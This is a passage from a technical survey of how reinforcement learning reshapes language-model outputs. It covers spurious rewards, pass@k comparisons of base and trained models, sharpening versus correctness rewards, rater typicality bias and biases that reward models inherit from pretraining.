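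With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mixture, the model began with a similar split between formats, and TinyGSM was still more accurate. But this time OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant format, and overall accuracy fell. The starting shares and accuracies therefore don't fully predict the outcome. If a model chose between two formats with fixed accuracies, exact gradient ascent would always move probability towards the more accurate one. But real training estimates the gradient from samples, and the model's accuracy within a format changes during training.

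The outcome also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets moved to solutions in ordinary language, although this was initially its least common format and less accurate than the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. If so, the format a model ends up using may depend on how much it can improve within each format, as well as on how accurate it is at the start.

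Training also standardised details that had no obvious effect on correctness. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM initially mixed single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its code, but used one kind consistently after reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that training will amplify incidental habits like this when the reward does not favour either form.

With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the small model trained on all three sets still produced mostly TinyGSM-style solutions but kept producing some in ordinary language. Its final accuracy was about the same.

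### Rewards that carry no information

A random reward contains no information about which responses are correct, so any consistent change must come from the model's existing tendencies, the prompts or the training algorithm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only a particular set of wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

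The team traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before reinforcement learning, it did this in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code. It was right 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. As a check, the team made the model begin every solution with a sentence about using Python, and accuracy rose by 15 points without any training.

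Amplifying an existing habit helps only if the habit leads to correct answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model from another family, used code in 98 per cent of its solutions but was more accurate without it. Random rewards generally did not improve the OLMo and Llama models, and made some of them worse. Rewards for correct answers also increased Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code at first, but code use later declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

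GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a random reward should raise each response's probability as often as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the clipping rule, which limits changes in a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which is above 1, but it can reach the lower one. Clipping can therefore restrict only decreases in its probability, which gives very probable tokens an advantage. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, although some runs still improved by chance.

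In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They calculate that clipping's effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They agree that clipping concentrates the model's probability on fewer responses, but find that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their view, an accurate model benefits because it produces few wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce.

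The gains from random rewards may also come from memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8 per cent. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. Those answers would also come from next-token training, so much of the dispute is about which existing tendency reinforcement learning amplifies.

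Memorisation can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper compared two checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Both trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the rollouts, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average, and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had generated them, the later one gained 4.5 points on average, and the earlier one gained 0.6.

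Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference between the two learners, because both received the same rewards for the same wrong responses. The gains also varied widely between runs. The later checkpoint's best run raised its score from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain across its 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Random rewards could bring out an ability the model already had, but not reliably.

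The prompt affects which tendencies training brings out. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best run with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent.

Clay and colleagues also varied the prompts, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 diverse user requests. With the mathematics problems, the model's distribution stayed concentrated and its accuracy on mathematics improved. With the user requests, its distribution quickly spread out, and its accuracy barely improved on one mathematics test and fell on another. They concluded that narrow prompts concentrate a model's distribution on what it was already likely to write, while broad prompts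 spread it out.

Their results for an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model complicate this conclusion. When the model was trained on 10,000 varied prompts, its distribution spread out after about 400 steps, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed. When it was trained on 100 mathematics problems, its distribution became slightly more concentrated, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. Its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points.

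Random rewards seem to have made the model settle on partly arbitrary responses, as happened when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for choosing 1 or 2. If training had simply strengthened the most likely answers, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time should have stayed accurate. The narrow and broad sets also differed in size, so the model saw each narrow prompt far more often. Clay and colleagues say this repetition drives the collapse, so it is hard to attribute the result to the range of subjects.

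### Separating the data from the objective

Post-training usually changes the data and the objective together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The models learned to predict labels of 0 or 1 for positions numbered 1 to 16. The simpler rules gave the label 1 to every position from some point onwards, while the richer rules gave it only to positions within an interval. A quarter of the training sequences followed an interval rule.

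The researchers could calculate what an ideal Bayesian predictor would do with any prior probability for interval rules, so they compared the model with these predictors to estimate the prior its behaviour implied. They then trained the model for another 20,000 steps under four conditions. The new data either kept the interval rules or left them out, and the objective was either the usual log-probability score or a reward equal to the probability the model gave the correct label.

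Leaving out the interval rules cut the implied prior from 0.25 to about one in 25 million, whichever objective the team used. The reward objective barely changed the prior but made the predictions far more extreme by multiplying their log-odds by eight to ten. At a factor of eight, a preference of 60 to 40 becomes about 26 to 1. This amplification has the same effect on these two-way predictions as lowering the temperature to one eighth.

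A reward can still change a prior. Clay and colleagues' reward raised the film line from 3.5 to almost 100 per cent because it favoured that response over all others. Li and colleagues rewarded correct predictions of labels that came from the same mixture of rules as before, so their reward did not favour any change in the probability the model gave each rule. They also calculated the reward directly from the probability of the correct label, without sampling responses, so a correct prediction counted even if the model would rarely have produced it. The experiment isolates the sharpening effect of a reward, but it leaves out the main obstacle that Clay and colleagues observed.

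The change in the prior was easy to undo. When the researchers restored the original data and objective, the original behaviour returned within 200 to 600 steps. Even after the interval rules disappeared from the data, the researchers could still detect evidence for them in the model's internal activity. A very low probability in a model's output therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the underlying ability.

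### From small experiments to large training runs

The basic mechanism in these experiments should carry over to larger models, because it comes from the training algorithm. A reward can reinforce a response only after the model has produced it, and responses that receive higher rewards become more probable relative to the others. The exact numbers are much less likely to carry over. A large run can sample many more responses to each question, so a starting probability of 0.3 per cent, which was too low for Qwen2-1.5B, might be enough.

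Clay and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single target, while large runs train the same weights on many problems. Training on easier problems can help with harder ones. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised one 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems from 33.4 to 43.6 per cent. But accuracy on recent AIME problems improved little or not at all unless the models had many attempts.

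A model's current accuracy also does not reliably predict what further training can achieve. Mao and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, to two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5 per cent, and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. Models with the same average accuracy can differ in which problems they almost solve and in how well they have learned the separate steps. Worked solutions in the midtraining data may prepare a model for reinforcement learning before its test scores improve.

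Small models are a poor guide to which habit will dominate in larger ones. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models of both tested sizes converged on one format, but the preferred format changed with size. Li and colleagues' finding about priors has some support in larger models. They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter checkpoints from the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families on the same label-prediction task, and RLVR didn't change any of their measures of how the models' predictions responded to evidence. This is not very surprising, because the task was unlike the mathematics and coding problems that those models had trained on.

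These experiments vary how likely a response is in a particular setting, not how common it is in general text, so none of them directly tests probability sensitivity. For example, the film line is famous, but Qwen3-8B never produced it in response to Clay and colleagues' prompt. The experiments do show that a low starting probability can prevent learning, and a correct answer may start with a low probability partly because it is uncommon text. To test that link, researchers would need to vary how common the correct answers are in pretraining and check whether the accuracy gap between common and uncommon answers survives reinforcement learning.

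## Comparisons of open models before and after reinforcement learning

Clay and colleagues chose the starting probability of a single response and measured how reinforcement learning changed it. Nobody can do this for everything a large model might write, but many developers publish weights from before and after reinforcement learning, so researchers can sample from both versions and compare them. Most of these comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while at large k, pass@k approximates the share of problems a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

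### How the curves cross

Suppose a test contains two kinds of problem in equal numbers. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves each kind in 10 per cent of its attempts. Afterwards, it solves the first kind in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

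| Attempts (k) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on one attempt, but the earlier model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts (k = 7). To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k samples that include at least one correct answer, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k). With one correct sample out of four, pass@2 is 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs include it.

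This example assumes that the trained model never solves the second kind of problem, which no experiment can confirm. If it succeeded in 0.1 per cent of attempts, its curve would look almost flat up to k = 32 but would reach 82 per cent by k = 1,000. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, calculated that a model with no success in 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about one in 2,700, at 95 per cent confidence. One model they tested solved none of a set of dice puzzles within four attempts and all of them within 8,192.

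Most of the comparisons below decode with a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which excludes the least probable tokens at every step. A solution that needs one of those tokens will never appear, however many samples the researchers draw, even though the model's weights give that solution some probability.

A trained model that falls behind its base model at large k has lost variety, but the pass@k curve doesn't show what kind of text it lost. The missing solutions could be unusual ones, as the theory of reinforcement learning suggests, or common ones, as when one model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments abandoned its most common format for a more accurate one. To find a preference for text common in the training data, researchers would have to sort the problems or solutions by how common they are, and the pass@k studies don't do that.

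### Which problems a model gains and loses

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought these crossing curves to wide attention. The team compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, to versions that other developers had trained with RLVR on mathematics. The trained versions were more accurate on one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually moved ahead when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The team found similar curves for programming and for mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those comparisons had already been instruction-tuned.

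The trained models rarely solved problems that they hadn't solved before training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of programming problems the paper lists individually, the earlier model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the earlier model had missed.

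With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a numerical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's success on these problems. It explains even less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

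The team also ran its own GRPO training without a KL penalty, using 2,000 competition problems and holding out 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-back problems | pass@256, held-back problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
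| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly fallen. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. A model trained with another algorithm, Reinforce++, slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on both sets of problems and on MATH500. Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently win at large k is therefore too strong for their own results, although the general trend is clear.

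Wu and colleagues proved that pass@k can't fall at any k if training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with a pass-or-fail reward. The losses must therefore come from differences between actual training and this ideal, such as correct responses that training never samples and updates on one question that change the answers to another. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the losses. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on one attempt stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. This may be partly because common training code doesn't optimise the intended penalty, as Shah and colleagues found.

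If a model starts solving ten problems and stops solving ten others, its average score stays the same, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did. Most of the starting models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text, so the comparison measures the effect of the later reinforcement learning, not of all training after the base model.

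| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 |

After reinforcement learning, the models could still solve the great majority of the questions they had solved before, but all of them lost more questions than they gained. They had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts at each question, except OLMo 2, which had 256. Some of the changes are due to luck, because even two runs of the same model would differ. A model that solves a question on average once in 8,192 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it in a run of that length. But luck should produce about as many gains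 as losses, so it can't plausibly explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could explain the narrow gaps for Phi-4 and OLMo 2.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41 per cent of problems on the first attempt and the fine-tuned model 36 per cent. With 256 attempts, the starting model solved 63 per cent, the fine-tuned model 67 and the DAPO model 55. DAPO reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on four of six tests, and fine-tuning on none. Further training on mathematics therefore does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Fine-tuning gives the model written solutions to learn from, whereas DAPO can reinforce only what the model writes itself.

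### What happens to the text

A text's perplexity under a model is the exponential of its average negative log-probability per token, so more probable text has lower perplexity. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems and sampled 16 responses to each from a base model and 16 from the same model after reinforcement learning. They then measured each response's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more probable responses.

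Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to showing that reinforcement learning moves a model towards text it already preferred. But the evidence is thin because it covers only two problems, and it measures probability given the question rather than output probability.

Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under a model before and after ProRL's training. Lower perplexity means that the model gives the text a higher probability. On the AIME 2024 questions that the model could solve only before training, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On the olympiad questions that it could solve only after training, the perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. The largest rise, from 8.76 to 14.91, was on AIME questions that neither version could solve. So where the trained model failed, it usually gave another model's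 solutions a lower probability than it had before training.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) counted distinct solutions. They drew 256 responses to each problem from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and grouped responses that shared enough short sequences of characters. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of groups of both correct and wrong responses. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning increased the number of correct groups, but many wrong groups remained.

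The number of wrong groups fell partly because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses to group. The fall in correct groups is harder to explain this way, because the trained models produced more correct responses than before, which would normally fall into more groups. However, the measure depends on wording, so one method written in two styles can count as two paths. The models were also trained on different data, which weakens the comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

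The team then split the responses into sentences and grouped the sentences by meaning into 2,000 clusters, treating each cluster as a reasoning step. A few steps were very common, and frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made this decline about two and a half times as steep, while fine-tuning made it about a third as steep. The models trained with reinforcement learning therefore relied more heavily on a small set of steps. The result doesn't show that these were the steps the base model used most, or that they are common in ordinary text.

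*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the probabilities that base and trained models gave to each token of their responses to AIME 2024 problems, and found that they were nearly the same for most tokens. The team then had the base model write solutions. During generation, they replaced a token with one sampled from the trained model whenever the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. Replacing about 10 per cent of the tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly.

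A small share of tokens can still make a solution very hard to find by chance. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, 10 per cent is 100 choices. If the base model had an even chance of making each choice itself, it would make all 100 about once in 10³⁰ attempts, though it might solve the problem without matching every one. The experiment shows that the base model can write most of a solution when something else corrects it at the right moments, but not that it would reach the solution unaided.

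The tokens whose log-probability rose most were ones that were improbable under the base model. This seems at first to contradict the theory that training favours what is already probable, but part of the explanation is arithmetic. A token with a probability of 0.8 can rise by a quarter at most, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise tenfold, so improbable tokens will tend to top any ranking by increase in log-probability.

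The rest depends on how often the model samples each token. When a token appears in a rollout, the size of the update to the logits is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets an update about five times as large as one with a probability of 0.8, but it appears only one eightieth as often, so the common token still gets the larger update on average.

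When the Qwen Pilot Team used nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.95 to filter improbable tokens out of the rollouts, the trained model did substantially worse, and stricter filters lowered performance further. Reinforcement learning evidently depends on the model occasionally choosing an unlikely token that works. Such a token can be an everyday word that is improbable at that point in the solution.

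### The case that training adds abilities

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of positions on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities. Some researchers hold that it only amplifies behaviour the base model already had, while others hold that it teaches new reasoning. Between these views, some argue that the outcome depends on how developers run the training, and others that it depends on the data.

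Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A softmax gives every token some probability, so strictly speaking any language model can already write any solution, and training could not add an ability. The question is only meaningful when the number of attempts is limited. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's starting model solved essentially none on its first attempt, while the trained model solved 88 per cent. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model reached 90 per cent. Yue and colleagues would call this improvement more efficient sampling. But for anyone who can make only a few attempts, or who has no program to pick out the right one, the trained model can do something that the starting model couldn't.

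ProRL is also the main example of prolonged training. Its developers ran GRPO for much longer than usual, partly by periodically resetting the reference model so that the KL penalty stopped pulling the policy back towards its starting point. On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL solved 49 per cent of problems within 16,384 attempts, compared with 35 per cent for its starting model, and there was no sign that the gap was about to close. Wu and colleagues counted 48 questions that the later version of ProRL gained, 39 of them outside mathematics.

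Some gains of this kind come from formatting. Wu and colleagues found that the checker often rejected the starting model's answers because of their form, such as a fraction written in typesetting code. Before counting correct answers, they rewrote the instructions and the checker so that these answers would be accepted. Without this correction, a model that has only learned the accepted format can appear to have learned a method for solving the problems. Loose checking biases the comparison the other way, because at large k a base model gets credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

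*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that both sides are right about different stages of training. Early on, the model exploits what already works and may lose other solutions. With enough further training, it explores more and begins to solve new problems. Wu and colleagues followed one model through 300 steps of DAPO and saw no such recovery. On olympiad problems, the number of questions the model could no longer solve grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number it had newly learned to solve fell from 13 to 5. On AIME 2025, the model briefly solved more problems than at the start, then fewer. The second stage may take more than 300 steps to reach, so the result narrows the two-stage account but does not refute it.

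Better-designed training can avoid the loss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples many responses to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those and harder problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can take a model past its earlier limits, but it doesn't show that a reward alone can, because the new solutions came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve.

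Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the sceptical view more directly. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more confident in what it already prefers, rewarding that preference should work as well as rewarding correct answers. They trained the same models both ways with the same algorithm. In the sharpening runs, a response's reward was its log-probability under the starting model. The other runs rewarded a correct final answer. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three competition tests, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

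| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 / 45.6% | 27.6 / 40.0% | 9.4 / 21.1% |
| Sharpening, best | 35.4 / 60.0% | 28.5 / 53.3% | 13.6 / 30.0% |
| Sharpening, final | 12.0 / 23.3% | 19.9 / 25.6% | 4.9 / 10.0% |
| Correct answers, best | 43.4 / 64.4% | 29.0 / 48.9% | 16.6 / 26.7% |
| Correct answers, final | 40.9 / 66.7% | 32.2 / 52.2% | 16.6 / 32.2% |

Rewarding correct answers gave higher accuracy on every test, and the gains lasted to the end of training. Sharpening raised accuracy for a while, but then accuracy collapsed. Shorter responses are generally more probable, so the model learned to write less and less. On an easier test, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 38 per cent to 2 per cent. When Mittal and colleagues made every response the same length during training, accuracy no longer collapsed and the Llama model finished at 44.5 per cent,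 compared with 50.6 per cent for the same model rewarded for correct answers.

These results rule out the simplest sceptical view, that the reward's content hardly matters, but they are compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the reward matters because it selects correct responses from those the model could already write. By contrast, sharpening of the kind that Mittal and colleagues tested raises the probability of likely responses even when they are wrong.

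The rise in pass@16 is not evidence of new abilities either, because pure sharpening raised it by 9 to 14 points without any information about which answers were right. At the best checkpoints, sharpening beat the correctness reward on two of the three tests. Sixteen attempts may be too few for the curves to cross. All three starting models had also gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about the step from a base model.

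Training a model to favour text it already found probable, as in the sharpening runs, raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 6 points before the collapse, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 14. A stronger preference for probable responses could therefore account for some of the improvement seen after reinforcement learning, but not all of it.

### Agents and the sharpening tax

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, which are plentiful in pretraining data. Base models might do less well on agent tasks, which require calling tools and responding to the results over many turns. Oh and colleagues tested this on three sets of agent tasks, using 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. They gave the base models simple instructions and a more lenient parser for their tool calls.

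In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model also overtook its post-trained version when given enough attempts. It completed over 85 per cent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56 per cent for the post-trained version. Larger base models needed fewer attempts to do this. The largest Gemma model needed about three, while the smallest still hadn't overtaken its post-trained version after 128.

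Post-training made the model's results on each WebShop task more consistent. The base model completed 88 per cent of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and completed no task on every attempt. After post-training, the model completed 26 per cent of tasks on every attempt and failed 44 per cent on every attempt. Amplification would have this effect, because it makes whichever action was already most probable nearly certain, whether that action is right or wrong.

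Oh and colleagues summarise the change as a "sharpening tax", which is how much the base model benefits from repeated attempts minus how much the post-trained model does. To measure this benefit for a budget of K attempts, they average the gap between pass@K and pass@k over every k below K, then divide by 1 − pass@1, the failure rate on a single attempt. In the example at the start of this section, with K = 7, the benefit is 0.249 for the base model and 0.035 for the post-trained model, so the tax is 0.21. With K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

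The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks than the base model at every k. For example, a base model might rise from 10 per cent on one attempt to 50 per cent on many, while its post-trained version scores 60 per cent however many attempts it has. The 36 cases therefore show that post-training usually reduces the benefit of trying again, but not that it makes models lose solutions they could find before.

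The comparison also covers all training after the base model, including supervised fine-tuning, and the developers haven't fully disclosed their training methods. Only the base models were given the special instructions, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15 to 49 per cent. The same instructions made the post-trained models perform worse, so each group had the setup that suited it better. But Oh and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the post-trained models for the main comparison, which may have kept some of them from using part of what they had learned through reinforcement learning.

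## Studies of the reward: do raters and reward models prefer probable text?

GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with two numbers showed that a model can lose variety in reinforcement learning even when the reward has no bias. But in RLHF the reward comes from human judgements, and people may prefer familiar text. If they do, training rewards the model directly for writing probable text, on top of the preference it already has from next-token training.

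### Do raters prefer typical text?

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge a statement truer and better when it is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, expected the raters who compare responses for RLHF to behave the same way. They called this typicality bias and modelled the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under a base model)

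If raters ignore typicality, α is zero.

Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted α to predict which response the raters had found more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the gap in typicality was one standard deviation, raters found the more typical response more helpful about 59 per cent of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

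The team also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used five base models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to check how often the preferred response was the more probable one. The rates ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 per cent, where chance would give 50. These figures are weaker evidence because the pairs weren't matched on correctness. A good base model may assign higher probability to correct responses, which raters should prefer anyway.

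Even in the matched pairs, two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness and relevance. A clear response may be both more helpful and easier to predict, in which case α partly measures quality. Length is another possible confounder. Later tokens in a response are usually easier to predict because more context precedes them, so a longer response may have a higher average probability per token. The regression had no term for length, so raters who liked longer answers could appear to like typical ones.

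The test also measured probability given the prompt, not output probability, so it doesn't show whether raters prefer text that is common in general.

### What typicality bias does to the optimum

Let q be a response's probability under the reference model and r its true quality. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies q by exp(reward ÷ β), so adding the typicality term gives

q × exp((r + α log q) ÷ β) = q^(1 + α/β) × exp(r ÷ β)

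For two responses of equal quality, the optimal policy raises their original odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and odds of 6 to 1 become 36 to 1. An unbiased reward would leave them at 6 to 1. Typicality bias therefore amplifies the preference for probable text even when training optimises the objective perfectly.

The bias also makes it harder for a rare good answer to overtake a common worse one. An answer that starts out a thousand times less probable needs a quality advantage of 6.9 × (α + β) to become equally probable, rather than the 6.9β it would need without the bias. Weakening the KL penalty lowers β but not α, so the policy still favors text that is probable under the reference model, because the reward favors it too.

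The size of this effect in practice is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token averages, but their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the reward depends on the average instead, the power for a response of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the power for a one-token answer is 12.4, which would turn odds of 6 to 1 into about 4.5 billion to 1. For a 200-token response, the power is only 1.057, and the same odds become 6.6 to 1.

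The effect on long responses can still matter, because their probabilities usually differ by far more than a factor of six. In the matched pairs, a gap of one standard deviation in typicality corresponded to a reward difference of about 0.35. At a β of 0.05, that multiplies the odds of the more typical response by about 1,100. The figure for one-token answers is a calculation that assumes raters apply the same α to single words, which the HelpSteer test does not show.

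Collecting more preferences wouldn't remove the raters' bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce it. The same paper found that mode collapse isn't inevitable after supervised fine-tuning. Depending on the model and the dataset, the output can be more varied than the target text.

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Their regression and derivation make it a plausible contributor, but they don't measure how much of the variety lost in RLHF is due to this bias. Measuring that would require training two policies on preferences that differ only in α, the strength of the bias.

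### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so it may have preferences that the raters never expressed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It used a method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), in which the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

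To test this more widely, the team used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. For questions about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

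The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings. The difference reappeared, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

This is good evidence that the first stage of training affects the reward, but weaker evidence of a general preference for common text. A reward model that scored words higher just for being common should rank the same words highly whether the question is about the best thing or the worst. The reversal suggests that reward models inherit something closer to the probability of a word given the question. The study also compares two families with each other, and "Love" and "Freedom" are both common words.

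A reward model also doesn't just copy a language model's probabilities. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* examined which tokens fine-tuned language models assigned the highest probability as answers, and these were mostly generic openings such as "The" and "A". The paper notes that a different prompt might have changed this.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested for inheritance in whole responses. The researchers collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Because some of the eight write better responses than others, they compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's text slightly higher than the other reward models did. This difference remained when they separated the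 reward models by the preference data used to train them.

A model's own text tends to be probable under that model, so this result fits an inherited preference for probable text. But Malik and colleagues compared texts by source rather than by probability, and shared formatting preferences or shared mistakes could produce the same result.

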